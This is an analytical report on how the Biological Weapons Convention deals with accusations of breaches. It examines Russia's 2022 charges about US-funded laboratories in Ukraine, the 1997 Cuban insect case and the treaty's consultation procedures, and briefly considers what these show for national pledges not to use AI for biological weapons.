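# False accusations of breaking biological weapons pledges, and what they mean for pledges on AI

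## How does the ban on biological weapons handle accusations?

In March 2022, less than two weeks into its invasion of Ukraine, Russia accused Ukraine of hosting a US-funded military biological programme in its laboratories, which would breach the treaty that bans biological weapons. Russia took the charge to a special meeting of the treaty's members in September and filed a formal complaint with the UN Security Council in October. The meeting ended without an agreed conclusion, and in November the Council declined to set up the investigation Russia wanted, according to Zanders's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (2023).

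The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans states from building and storing biological weapons. It opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It had 187 member states by November 2024, according to Jakob, Kloth and Mergler's *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons* (2024). The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of such weapons in war but left states free to build and store them.

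### What Article I bans

Under Article I, members undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain a biological agent or toxin without a peaceful reason for having that type in that amount. The article accepts "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", where prophylactic means preventing disease. The ban also covers weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. The article does not list use or research among the forbidden activities, though members have repeatedly affirmed at their review conferences that it also rules out use.

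The ban also has no list of forbidden germs. Under its purpose test, holding an agent is allowed only if there is a peaceful reason for holding that type in that amount.

Whether keeping a pathogen breaches the ban depends on the purpose. A laboratory that tests anthrax vaccines can lawfully keep twenty vials of live *Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax, and so can a veterinary service that has to recognise the disease in cattle. An institute that keeps the same vials to choose the hardiest strain to load into a spray tank is in breach. Quantity helps identify the purpose in extreme cases, since a vaccine group would struggle to explain a tonne of dried spores, but it is little help with twenty vials.

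*The INTENT Framework*, a paper by Bijl, Cürük and Ding on how to put the treaty's vague definition into practice, argues that the wording has aged well because it is not tied to any technology. A pathogen designed with AI for a hostile purpose is still a biological agent, so the ban covers it without amendment. But the paper also lists two drawbacks: intent is very hard to prove, and states can disagree about what the definition covers. When Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop-eating insect on the island, Denmark and the Netherlands replied that the BWC does not cover insects.

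The difficulty of proving intent matters most when a state is accused. The accuser can point to a freezer, a pathogen and a foreign donor that are all real and openly documented, and has to add only the claim that their purpose is to make weapons. The accused state can show what is in the freezer, but that doesn't prove it has no plan to make a weapon.

### A treaty without inspectors

No body has the standing authority to send inspectors into a laboratory or to rule that a member has broken the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention has a support unit, which circulates documents and runs a sponsorship programme for delegates, and a review conference that meets roughly every five years. Chemical weapons are covered by a separate treaty, in force since 1997, which has its own organisation in The Hague to deal with alleged violations.

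Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) began negotiating a legally binding verification system in 1994, but the talks collapsed in 2001, the year the United States rejected the draft text. According to Jakob and colleagues, members then had no substantial discussion of verification at official BWC meetings until 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference assigned the topic to a new working group. States still disagree about whether anyone can usefully verify biological work, and about what verification should achieve.

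That group works by consensus and has little time left. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports from the meeting in Geneva, describes a draft report with 90.6 per cent of its text provisionally agreed by 18 August 2026. States may still abandon every agreed paragraph if the whole document fails. The remaining disputes were serious, and the United States had raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. The last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027.

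### Consultation, complaint and cooperation

The BWC has no inspectors. Two of its provisions give members ways to pursue a suspected violation, and a third affects what the accused can say in reply.

Article V commits members to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problems with the treaty. They can do this through a quiet conversation between two governments or an exchange of diplomatic notes. Review conferences in 1986 and 1991 added a more public option, the formal consultative meeting, which any member can request and all members may attend. There have been two, in 1997 at Cuba's request and in 2022 at Russia's. Any conclusion needs consensus, so the accuser and the accused would both have to agree to it. The drafters borrowed from a 1971 treaty on keeping nuclear weapons off the seabed, but Zanders points out that they left out its paragraph on verification.

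Article VI provides a more serious option. A member that "finds" another in breach may complain to the Security Council, and should include "all possible evidence". All members agree to cooperate with any investigation the Council "may initiate", but the Council does not have to initiate one, and the article contains no guidance on how to run it. No member had filed such a complaint before October 2022.

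Article X calls for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes, which many poorer members value as a benefit of joining. It matters in disputes because the same assistance can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose. A rich state that equips a foreign laboratory to diagnose plague may be doing what Article X encourages, but if the laboratory's real purpose were to prepare plague as a weapon, the shipment would be part of a breach of Article I. In 2022 the United States described much of its assistance to Ukraine as cooperation under Article X.

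The confidence-building measures are also meant to prevent suspicion. They are yearly reports, introduced in 1987, in which member states describe their high-risk laboratories, biodefence work, vaccine production and disease outbreaks. In principle, many years of reports let others see what is normal for a country and notice when something changes.

In practice the reports do less than that. Members regard them as a political duty, with no penalty for skipping one, and until 2021 fewer than half of the members submitted theirs. The share reached 59 per cent in 2024, with 111 reports, the highest figure up to then. Members have no joint procedure for checking whether a report is accurate or complete, and the contents stay confidential unless the state that wrote them agrees to publish. A diligent state can build up a useful record this way, but anyone who already distrusts that state will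 object that it wrote the record itself.

### What the UN Secretary-General can investigate

The only international instrument for sending experts to the scene is the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which is separate from the BWC and dates from a 1987 General Assembly resolution. Any UN member can report a suspected attack with chemical, biological or toxin weapons, and the Secretary-General can then send a team to establish the facts. This doesn't require a Security Council vote, so the permanent members can't veto it. However, the team needs the consent of the country it would visit.

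The ban on biological weapons has no permanent staff of investigators. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) keeps a roster of people and laboratories that governments have nominated. In November 2024 it listed 638 qualified experts, 129 consultants and 92 laboratories. UNODA's *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* calls the Mechanism the only international one for investigating the alleged use of biological weapons.

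The Mechanism's mandate covers the alleged use of biological weapons, but not accusations that a state is developing, producing or storing them. Accusations about laboratories are normally of the second kind. Zanders concludes that the Mechanism had no role at the 2022 meeting because Russia had not alleged there that anyone had used a biological weapon. An accusation about development therefore goes to the accused government, to a meeting that needs consensus or to the Security Council. As of late 2024, the Mechanism had never investigated a suspected biological attack, as all its cases had concerned chemical weapons or toxins.

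The rules of the Secretary-General's Mechanism are now in dispute. In October 2026 Russia, China and 16 other states called on the Secretary-General to organise a review of its procedures, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The procedures date from 1989, though experts updated the technical appendices in 2007. Two years before the call, Jakob and colleagues had noted that critics saw proposals to reopen the procedures as attempts to undermine the Mechanism's independence.

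### Why the Pentagon paid for laboratories abroad

The United States helped fund the laboratories in the 2022 case for reasons that go back to the break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991. Soviet weapons depots, test sites and research institutes were now spread across several new countries, and the command system that had overseen them had fallen apart. The United States set up the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme that year to secure the weapons and the sites.

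The work was mostly nuclear at first, which largely explains why the Defense Department paid for it, since guarding warheads is a defence job. The programme soon expanded to chemical and biological sites, and a Pentagon agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, later took over the spending.

Western governments worried as much about the weapons scientists as about the buildings. The scientists were losing their salaries and their standing, and some might sell what they knew. So the United States and its partners paid them to do civilian research. In 1994 the EU, Japan, Russia and the United States founded a centre in Moscow for this purpose, and a sister centre in Kyiv served Ukraine and several other former Soviet states. Russia belonged to the Moscow centre until President Dmitry Medvedev announced its withdrawal in 2010. Over time the biological side of the threat reduction programme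 moved towards laboratory safety and disease surveillance.

Ukraine's part is based on an agreement of 29 August 2005 between the US Defense Department and Ukraine's Ministry of Health. Its stated aim is to stop the spread of technology, pathogens and expertise that could help someone develop biological weapons. The text is public, and the United States has described its collaborations abroad in its reports to BWC members.

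The American military pays for work on dangerous pathogens in a country on Russia's border, and even an accurate summary of this arrangement sounds a bit like an accusation. Moscow still objects to such arrangements. In September 2026, according to Interfax's *Лавров отметил зарубежную военно-биологическую активность под мирными предлогами*, the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that military-biological activity by certain states outside their own territory, under the pretext of peaceful cooperation, raised serious questions about compliance. He also called for a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. A country can reasonably want to know what a foreign defence ministry is doing next door, but the foreign funding is not itself a breach. Under the purpose test, the accuser still has to show what the work was for.

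### Four kinds of accusation

Some accusations are true. In the 1980s Iran told the UN that Iraq was attacking it with chemical weapons, and UN experts confirmed it.

Other false accusations are honest mistakes, possibly including one the United States made in the early 1980s. It accused Lao and Vietnamese forces of using toxins, which became known as "yellow rain", against the Hmong people of Laos. The accused governments refused to cooperate, the UN's experts reached no firm conclusion, and independent specialists later decided that the yellow rain probably had a natural cause. Whether the accusation was an honest mistake depends on what officials in Washington believed at the time, which can't be learned by studying the yellow rain itself.

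An accuser can also know that its accusation is false, but proving this usually takes evidence from the accuser's side, such as internal papers or a witness. Zanders, who has advised the Belgian and EU delegations at BWC meetings, calls Russia's 2022 campaign disinformation, and so do Jakob and colleagues. The word normally implies that Moscow knew the charge was false, which evidence against the charge does not prove on its own.

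Some accusations cannot be settled on the public evidence. After the 1997 meeting on Cuba's charge, the British chair reported that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion". His reasons included the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time.

A "false accusation" can be an honest mistake or a lie. A lack of evidence is also easy to confuse with a finding of innocence. In 1992 Armenia asked for a UN investigation to clear itself of a charge that it had used chemical weapons against Azerbaijan, and the investigators found no evidence of chemical weapons. In 2022 UNODA told the Security Council that it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but also that it had neither the mandate nor the resources to investigate. UNODA's statement counts against Russia's charge that Ukraine had such a programme, but less than an investigation that found no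 evidence would have.

An AI disavowal is a state's public pledge not to use AI to develop biological or chemical weapons. If Bijl and colleagues are right about the treaty's reach, the pledge would forbid little on biological weapons that Article I does not already forbid. But it would draw attention to a particular kind of dual-use research, meaning research with a peaceful purpose whose results or tools could also serve a weapons programme. In August 2026 the chair of the BWC working group pointed to recent reports of AI-designed viruses and mentioned both new security challenges and medical opportunities. A model that helps design viruses raises the same doubt as the freezer of anthrax, because outsiders cannot see its purpose. Would a pledge about such work invite accusations that nobody can settle, or could states write one that makes a false charge easier to expose?

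## What did Russia allege about laboratories in Ukraine, and did its evidence support it?

Russia's evidence did not support the charge. The papers it submitted in Geneva in September 2022 describe real laboratories, pathogens and Pentagon funding, but nothing they cite shows anyone trying to make a weapon. For most of its argument, Russia read a hostile purpose into facts that were already public. Some of its questions were fair, and one or two may never have been fully answered.

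### The claims before the invasion

The accusation was more than eight years old by then. Zanders traces it to an online article of October 2013, which attacked the construction of a high-containment laboratory near Merefa, outside Kharkiv. Its author linked the site to a worldwide network that the Pentagon was supposedly using to collect other countries' pathogens for an American weapons programme. Another article, in November 2014, presented the laboratories as encircling Russia. Similar stories about a US-funded laboratory in Georgia had started a little earlier.

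A Bulgarian blogger, Dilyana Gaytandzhieva, then added documents to the story. Her posts from before the 2022 invasion often reproduced papers that Russia later presented as evidence. Zanders thinks some of these papers may have come from an anti-plague station in Crimea, which had received EU support before Russia annexed the peninsula in 2014.

By late 2021, senior members of the Russian and Chinese governments had taken up the allegations. *Allegations against the US and Ukraine* (2022), a brief from a project that monitors disinformation about biological weapons, dates this change to October 2021, when the two countries' foreign ministers complained of more than 200 "opaque" American laboratories abroad. On 4 February 2022, twenty days before Russia invaded Ukraine, Presidents Xi and Putin expressed concern about US compliance in a joint statement.

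After invading Ukraine, Russia began claiming that it had captured proof. On 6 March its foreign ministry tweeted a defence ministry claim to have found signs that Kyiv had tried to erase traces of the programme in an emergency clean-up. Lieutenant General Igor Kirillov, the head of Russia's nuclear, biological and chemical protection troops, added to the allegations in briefings through the rest of the month. Parachini (2022), in *Russian lies could undermine international arms control agreements*, recalls much wilder official claims about specially trained migratory birds and experiments that turned Ukrainian soldiers into "the most cruel monsters". The main paper of questions that Russia put to Washington in Geneva includes the claim about birds but not the one about soldiers.

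### Forty-six laboratories

Russia's *Questions to Ukraine regarding compliance with obligations* (2022) claimed that more than two thousand pages of documents confirmed American-controlled research on dangerous pathogens in 46 Ukrainian laboratories.

Three months earlier, in June 2022, the U.S. Department of Defense had published the same number in its *Fact Sheet on WMD Threat Reduction Efforts*. The department said the United States had supported 46 Ukrainian "laboratories, health facilities, and disease diagnostic sites" over two decades. Ukraine owned and ran the laboratories, and the help was for safety, security and disease surveillance. Nobody disputed the figure, but Russia had described a mixed list of places that received help as 46 laboratories that did research under foreign orders.

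Russia's papers are also inconsistent about how many of the laboratories were military. The Russian Federation's *Questions to the United States regarding compliance with the obligations* (2022) counts 30 laboratories in 14 towns and lists Ukrainian military laboratories in four cities among the recipients. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) describes all 30 as facilities of Ukraine's defence ministry. (Article IV obliges members to prevent banned activity on any territory they control.) The difference matters because a diagnostic laboratory sounds much less sinister under a health ministry than under an army.

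Russia described many of its documents as classified, but Zanders found that many of the detailed ones had been on open websites for years, including the sites of the US embassy in Kyiv and the science centre there that funded former weapons scientists. Members of the US Congress had discussed the project money in open hearings, and the researchers had published their results. A group of independent Russian scientists reviewed the documents that Moscow said it had seized. In an open letter that Parachini quotes, they called the evidence "obviously false" and wrote that it did not imply any development of biological weapons.

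### The tubes in Odesa

Russia's best point concerned the Mechnikov Anti-Plague Institute in Odesa. Officials from Ukraine's health ministry made a routine inspection there in December 2018 and counted 654 strains of bacteria, 422 of them cholera. The institute could not produce records of the strains' condition or explain why it needed so many tubes of the same strains. It had done only three research studies that year, and only one used the live collection. Russia concluded that no peaceful purpose could justify the stock, so Ukraine had breached Article I.

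This argument is at least relevant under the purpose test, because a member that cannot explain why it keeps many duplicates should expect to be asked about them.

But missing records are poor evidence of a hostile plan, because one would expect them in an old, underused collection that nobody had sorted out. Russia's own paper supports this explanation. Some of the material came from a defunct company that had used it to make diagnostic and immunological preparations, under an arrangement made in 2002, three years before Ukraine signed its agreement with the Pentagon. Scientists also hardly used the collection, which would be odd if it were part of an active weapons programme.

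The paper also has careless errors. It dates the inspection report to February 2018, ten months before the inspection. One of its questions refers to "more than two thousand storage units", but its separate counts of stored items add up to 1,553. The total passes two thousand only if the 654 strains are added, which may count some material twice.

Russia also argued that the collections did not match Ukraine's diseases. It said that measles, rubella and tuberculosis were making Ukrainians ill, while the Americans paid for work on anthrax, tularaemia (a bacterial disease that people catch mainly from wild animals) and other agents that weapons programmes have favoured.

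Moscow's own account of public health in Ukraine weakens this claim. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *On the sanitary and epidemiological situation in Ukraine* (2022) lists cholera among the most urgent problems, citing an outbreak of 54 cases in Mariupol in 2011, and reports natural pockets of tularaemia throughout the country. It also says measles had spread because too few children were vaccinated. More vaccine would help with that, unlike more work on strain collections.

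The programme's purpose could also explain the choice of pathogens. The Pentagon was paying to keep dangerous germs out of the wrong hands, so it gave priority to germs that someone might want for a weapon. A weapons programme would choose much the same germs, so the choice doesn't show which kind of programme this was.

Russia's strongest example was a Pentagon-funded project on glanders, an animal disease that Russia said had never occurred in Ukraine. But the paper gives the label TAP-6 both to this project and to a survey of swine fever in wild boar. Russia also found the boar survey suspicious because it covered regions near the Russian border. The same paper puts Russia's losses from African swine fever at more than 47 billion roubles between 2008 and 2021, which seems a good reason to monitor the boar.

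American and Ukrainian experts answered in Geneva by explaining the programme as a whole. The US State Department's public summary, *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Price, 2022), lists public health facilities, laboratory safety and disease surveillance, but does not mention the Odesa duplicates. According to Zanders, Ukraine had also told BWC members about its disease surveillance in four working papers as far back as 2004.

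### What the Pentagon paid for

Both sides agreed that the Pentagon had funded the laboratories, and Russia based its case on the conditions attached to the money. The 2005 agreement allows Pentagon representatives to take part in the work, provides for strains to be sent to the United States, and lets the two governments restrict some information. Russia argued that the Ukrainian health ministry was a front for an American military programme.

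The terms look worse in one Russian paper than in another. In its questions to the United States, Russia claimed that Ukraine had to hand over copies of all the strains it collected, and that information about the work was sensitive by default. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry's paper on Article IV, strains go to the United States only on request, and results "may" be restricted. The ministry argues that the clause would create the legal conditions for a violation if the United States asked for strains because they were unusually dangerous or drug-resistant, but the paper cites no such request.

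The US delegation invoked Article X and pointed out that Russia had taken part in such work itself. Quinn (2022) reports in *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges* that Russia was a founding partner in the threat reduction work and received the same kind of help until it ended the cooperation in 2014. The U.S. Department of Defense also claims that Russia, while it sat on the board of the science centre in Moscow, repeatedly approved the same projects in other former Soviet states that it now condemns. The Department is an interested party, but Parachini adds that Russian scientists had visited the Ukrainian laboratories and had reported nothing like what their government now alleged.

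Russia also complained that the yearly American confidence-building reports left out work abroad. The United States pointed to its disclosures under Article X. Both can be right, because the Article X disclosures are separate from the yearly reports, and someone who read only the yearly reports could have missed the programme in Ukraine.

The evidence most awkward for Kyiv came from the Kherson branch of Ukraine's own security service, which had warned that the Pentagon programme was meant to establish control over laboratories that studied pathogens usable in weapons. Russia quoted this warning as inside confirmation of its allegations. But the longer extract in the Foreign Ministry's paper reads like ordinary counter-intelligence concern. The officers feared that foreigners would get into the laboratories and learn about Ukraine's own work. They also feared that someone might use the data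 for "accusing our country of involvement in the development of biological weapons", so their warning hardly confirms that the accusation was true.

Russia based its claim that birds and bats could be used as weapons on two projects that studied migratory species. It noted that the animals carried dangerous infections and crossed its border, and inferred that they "can be considered as delivery means". The United States answered that the bird studies collected data on avian diseases as part of a long-running international effort, encouraged by the World Health Organization (WHO), to understand how bird flu spreads. Wild birds naturally carry flu across borders, so a survey of them will include border regions.

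Kirillov reasoned in a similar way about a study of fevers that took blood from volunteers. Nebenzia (2022) sent Kirillov's briefing of 31 March to the UN in *Letter dated 1 April 2022 from the Permanent Representative*. In the briefing, Kirillov cited an ethics document that told staff to report any serious incident, including a volunteer's death, within 24 hours, and he asked what life-threatening tests this could refer to. Rules like this are standard in research on people. Kirillov acknowledged that the study plan involved only ordinary blood samples, but he still treated it as grounds for suspicion, saying Russia could not rule out that the plan was "the tip of the iceberg" and that researchers were really infecting the volunteers.

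### The patent and the drone

Russia's charge that the United States was developing the means to deliver biological weapons relied heavily on a US patent, granted in 2015, for a drone that would release infected insects. The patent openly describes using the drone against enemy troops. Russia argued that US law requires a complete description of the actual machine before a patent is granted, and that the drone must therefore exist and be ready to manufacture.

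In a reply quoted by Quinn, the United States said that granting a patent does not breach the treaty, because a patent gives its owner no right to make the invention, only the right to stop others from making it. The United States added that other members, including Russia, had issued similar patents, and suggested talks on how to spot and handle such applications. Kirillov said the Americans had evaded the question, the Russian state news agency TASS reported.

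American officials had answered the legal part of the complaint, and had given Moscow much the same reply in 2018. A working version of the patented device would be a serious matter under Article I, but a patent is only a description, even if it is detailed enough to build from. Russia offered no evidence that anyone had built the device or that it had any connection with Ukraine. The complaint has some merit as a criticism of patent offices, and the United States more or less conceded this by offering talks.

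The evidence about the Turkish drone did have a connection to Ukraine. Kirillov produced a letter from December 2021 in which Motor Sich, a Ukrainian company, asked the maker of the Bayraktar drones whether they could carry aerosol spraying equipment. He said such drones could attack Russia if someone filled the containers with biological agents. In his next sentence he dropped that condition and treated the letter as proof that Kyiv was developing a means of delivery.

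A letter asking whether a military drone could carry a sprayer does not show that anybody ordered or built the sprayer, or chose a biological agent to put in it. It is still fair to ask why the company wanted one. Lentzos's *Biological weapon allegations* lists the drone among the four issues that Russia concentrated on in Geneva, and records that the United States and Ukraine rejected the claims in statements and presentations. An explanation from Motor Sich, with the manufacturer's reply, would have been more useful than a general denial.

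### Why Ukraine destroyed samples

Ukraine did destroy pathogen samples when the war began. According to Kirillov, the health ministry ordered this on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded, after part of the collections had been moved to the United States. Russia interpreted the destruction as an effort to get rid of evidence.

According to Zanders, Ukrainian scientists were also following WHO advice when they destroyed the cultures. The WHO was worried that an attack on a laboratory, or untrained soldiers handling its contents, could cause a serious biological incident. Frozen cultures are safe while the building is intact, the power stays on and trained staff control access, but an invasion threatens all three. Destroying the cultures removes the danger, but researchers lose strains they may have spent years collecting.

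The advice makes sense for any laboratory with dangerous pathogens in a war zone, whatever it was using them for, which greatly weakens Russia's inference. Destroying the tubes does not help to prove innocence either, because no later inspector could have examined them.

Russia also cited remarks by Victoria Nuland, a senior US diplomat, as evidence. On 8 March she told a Senate committee that Ukraine had biological research facilities and that she was concerned Russian forces might seize them. The Foreign Ministry's paper treats her concern as a possible sign of secret research, but someone worried only about an accident or about soldiers taking cultures would have said the same thing.

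The clearest unresolved point is Russia's accusation that Ukraine destroyed documents as well as samples, which advice about pathogens doesn't explain. In *Briefing by the chief of nuclear biologic and chemical protection troops*, an account of the Geneva meeting reposted by The Duran, Kirillov complains that this question went without comment and that the Ukrainian delegation replied that it was not on trial. He also complains that the answers on samples sent abroad were too vague for anyone to judge how many had gone or how often. Ward (2022), in *United States Right of Reply*, told BWC members that the United States and Ukraine had "fully addressed" Russia's concerns. Staff fleeing an invasion may have good reasons to burn files, such as protecting colleagues' names, but Ward's reply is less specific than Kirillov's complaint.

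### Why Russia made the charge

In its questions to Ukraine, Russia described laboratories in former Soviet states as a direct threat to its security, and argued that they let the United States get close to Russia's borders in a way that nuclear weapons based in NATO countries did not. In May 2022 its UN ambassador cited this alleged danger to justify the invasion of Ukraine. Russia and China had also called for new talks on a binding protocol with verification, which many states with no sympathy for the accusation would support.

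Outside observers mostly saw the allegations as a distraction. *Allegations against the US and Ukraine* describes the request for the Geneva meeting as an effort to draw attention away from the war. Parachini thinks the story also helped keep up support at home as Russian losses grew. Zanders says the motives are uncertain but may partly come from Putin's wish to restore control over former Soviet territory as several countries there moved closer to the EU and NATO.

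The most alarming explanation is that Russia wanted a pretext for using chemical or biological weapons itself. In March 2022, Lentzos recounts, NATO and the G7 disclosed intelligence that Russia might use its allegations this way, and warned of severe consequences. A government that has spent weeks accusing its enemy of keeping such weapons can blame the enemy when one is used. But the warning was about what Russia might do, so it is weak evidence of why Russia made the claims.

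None of this proves what officials in Moscow believed. They had ample opportunity to learn that their evidence was weak, since their government had been a partner in the same kind of work and many of the papers they called secret were easy to find online. Still, a government can sincerely dislike a rival's defence ministry funding laboratories in a neighbouring country and also know that it has little evidence of weapons.

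### What the UN did not know

On 11 March 2022 the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine. UN disarmament officials repeated this on 18 March, in May and in October. Nakamitsu's deputy, Adedeji Ebo, added in October that the UN had no mandate or capacity to investigate, according to Global Issues' *UN still sees no sign of biological weapons in Ukraine* (2022).

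Supporters of Ukraine have tended to read too much into Nakamitsu's statement. The Pentagon's fact sheet says that Ukraine has no biological weapons programme and that Nakamitsu "similarly stated" that the UN was not aware of one. Her claim is weaker, because her office had no inspectors and would have been just as unaware of a well-hidden programme. The Soviet Union ran an enormous one for years while it was a member of the BWC.

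The governments that rejected the charge also made different claims. After listening to both sides in Geneva, Canada reached the "unambiguous conclusion" that the US-supported work fully complied with the treaty, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Statement by Canada to Formal Article V Consultative Meeting* (2022). Switzerland said that Russia had not substantiated its allegations and that its material did not show that Ukraine or the United States had broken the treaty. The Swiss wording fits the evidence better, because the delegates in Geneva had heard presentations and read documents, but no UN team had inspected the laboratories.

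## What did the 2022 consultative meeting under Article V settle?

The meeting did not settle whether Ukraine or the United States had broken the treaty. Members could reach a finding only by consensus, so Russia, Ukraine and the United States would all have had to agree. But the week in Geneva showed that no other government would formally repeat Russia's charge, and it put much of the argument on the public record.

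### A promise to consult

The duty to consult in Article V is broad, and Zanders notes that a member can raise a problem without implying that anyone has breached the treaty. Members may also consult through "appropriate international procedures within the framework of the United Nations", but Article V does not specify any.

Article V does not explain how to call a consultative meeting. Members first agreed on the idea of a meeting of experts in 1980, and the next two review conferences added the procedure. A member that wants a meeting writes to at least one of the treaty's depositaries, the three governments that look after its official texts (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). In both 1997 and 2022, members met informally about a month after the request and opened the formal meeting within two months. Review conferences have also repeatedly affirmed that a state accused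 of a breach should give a specific and timely response.

The consensus rule prevents a large bloc from convicting a rival on thin evidence, as could happen under majority voting. But it also lets an accused state block a finding of guilt and its accuser block a finding of innocence, whatever the other members think.

In 1972, the year the treaty opened for signature, the legal scholar Jozef Goldblat wrote that direct consultation is redundant between friendly states and "inoperative when allegations of breaches are made by countries at war", or by states that won't cooperate for some other reason. He also doubted that other parts of the UN could do much without a specific mandate. The review conferences later added a meeting and a chair, but Goldblat's objection still applies because two hostile governments still have to agree on the result.

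### Cuba's insects

The only earlier case began on 21 October 1996, when a US State Department plane used in anti-drug operations flew over Cuba on its way from Florida to Grand Cayman. Cuba had authorised the flight. The Cubans said a civilian pilot flying below had seen the plane give off some kind of smoke (Lentzos and Littlewood, 2022). The US said the crew had been signalling to the other aircraft for safety. In December, Cuba found an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, a crop-eating insect, and concluded that the plane had released the insects.

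Cuba tried other channels for six months before it asked for a meeting. It requested an explanation from the United States on 26 December and was not satisfied with the answer it received in February. It asked the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization for help against the insects. In April it wrote to the UN Secretary-General, linking the outbreak to the BWC, and the US State Department called the charge "deliberate disinformation". In May it addressed the UN Disarmament Commission, which took no concrete action. Cuba invoked Article V on 30 June 1997 and asked Russia, as a depositary, to convene the members.

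The treaty's members met from 25 to 27 August under a British chair. Lentzos and Littlewood count 74 members attending, while *Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention* (Quinn, 2022) gives 75, plus three states that had signed the treaty but not joined it. Cuba and the United States had limited time on the first day to make their cases, and several delegations said they could not reach a conclusion so quickly. Members therefore agreed that states could send comments, including from their own technical experts, by 27 September, and that the chair would report by the end of the year.

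Twelve states did so. Lentzos and Littlewood cite an analysis by the researcher Jonathan Tucker, who found that eight members, including Canada, saw no link between the flight and the infestation. China and Vietnam said they could not tell, and only North Korea supported Cuba. On 15 December the chair reported that he could not reach a definitive conclusion. He added that the case showed how much the treaty needed an effective protocol, which members were then negotiating.

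Both governments had ways to get better evidence. Cuba asked for a mechanism to investigate its suspicions, but the United States opposed this, saying it had already given the facts. Because Cuba was alleging an actual attack, it could also have asked the Secretary-General to investigate, but it never did. The United States could have sought an independent DNA analysis to find out where the insects came from. Zanders thinks technical advice would not have changed the outcome, because Cuba and the United States both had to agree on one. That is probably right about the formal outcome, though a DNA result might still have persuaded the governments that could not decide.

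Cuba dropped the matter after the chair's letter, and Tucker thought the country had seemed satisfied just to air the charge. The proceedings were confidential. In 2023, *Treaties are like roses*, a 2022 article by Zanders in CBRNe World, was still the only account that drew on the meeting's documents.

### Sixteen days of letters

The Trench's *Maintaining treaty integrity in the face of biological disinformation warfare* (2022) points out that Russia's case, unlike Cuba's, involved one depositary accusing another, and both were permanent members of the Security Council. Russia had also spent the spring making its charge in public, holding press conferences and taking the matter to the Security Council three times, but Zanders found no sign that it had consulted either accused government in those months. Lentzos and Littlewood call this odd, because states are generally expected to use Article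 V for a lower-level discussion before going to the Council.

On 13 June 2022 Russia sent the United States a diplomatic note with supporting documents and asked for a reply within ten days. The United States replied on 23 June that the documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable". It asked for legible copies and promised a response within 30 days of receiving them. Russia refused on 28 June and the next day requested a formal consultative meeting to start on 18 July.

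Russia said it called the meeting because it had received no replies from the United States or Ukraine. The United States had replied, but Lentzos records that Russia did not consider the answer "substantive", which is a more defensible complaint. Ukraine's opening statement in Geneva did not mention any consultations before the meeting, so Russia may never have put its questions to Kyiv directly.

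Russia would have lost very little by sending better copies. If it had sent them on 28 June, the American answer would have been due by 28 July, four weeks before the meeting opened. Cuba, which had much less diplomatic influence, had spent half a year looking for an answer before it requested a consultative meeting.

In a paper quoted by the Arms Control Association, the United States also complained that the note did not contain "any actual questions". The main paper that Russia later submitted against the United States, "Questions to the United States", has the same fault. Despite the title, Russia filled its 17 paragraphs with assertions, concluded that the work in Ukraine violated Article I, and told the United States to remedy the situation quickly. The United States could not easily satisfy Russia by rebutting such a paper.

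### The week in Geneva

Members opened the meeting on 26 August with a short procedural session and began the main discussion on 5 September. Nobody had worked out detailed procedures after the 1997 meeting, so they borrowed those of the 2016 review conference. They elected a Hungarian chair, György Molnár. Hungary had presided over the previous review conference, as Britain had before the 1997 meeting, and Zanders says this informal argument for a Hungarian chair helped to avoid a deadlock.

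The 2022 meeting was closed to outsiders, and members agreed not to broadcast it or keep summary records. But unlike at the earlier meeting that Cuba requested, any state could have its statements published as official papers. More than 70 are available, so the 2022 meeting is much easier to study, and anyone can compare Russia's documents with the replies.

The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) gives the order of events. Russia presented its case on 5 September, and Ukraine and the United States responded that day and the next. On 7 September, 42 members made national statements, followed by Syria, which had signed the treaty but not joined it. Russia, Ukraine and the United States then had another chance to speak. The chair's closing session was on 9 September, after a day of separate consultations with Russia and the United States.

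Ukraine and the United States had prepared answers to the concerns they knew about, but the Russian delegation kept raising other issues. Zanders writes that this exasperated most other participants, regardless of region. One senior diplomat told him that the proceedings were ugly and that Russia repeatedly interrupted speakers, especially when they mentioned the war. Another thought Russia did not want answers. Both diplomats are anonymous, and Zanders is an EU adviser, so this account is not neutral.

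Even so, accused states can't prepare for new charges raised during a meeting with a fixed closing date, and some of those charges will still be unanswered when it ends. At the end of the week, the head of the Russian delegation said that "the overwhelming majority of the claims put forward by Russia have gone unanswered". Zanders disagrees, writing that Ukraine and the United States answered Russia's numerous questions in detail. In any case, a count of unanswered claims means little if the accuser can keep adding claims.

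On 5 September, the first day of the resumed session, Russia was also already passing round a draft statement on the outcome and looking for co-sponsors. According to Ward, who led the US delegation, the draft stated that Ukraine and the United States had failed to answer questions about the laboratories, although the two countries had not yet begun their joint presentation. Ward was a party to the dispute, but Zanders also reports that the draft was circulating that day and that it deplored the outcome.

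A delegation might prepare a draft in advance and change it after hearing the other side, and Russia and its co-sponsors had four days to do that. The statement Belarus presented on the last day still reached the conclusion Ward had described, which is good evidence that the replies made no difference to Russia's position.

### How the 90 states divided

Lentzos used the national and group statements, press releases and other documents to work out where each of the 90 states stood. By her count, these were 89 members of the treaty plus Syria.

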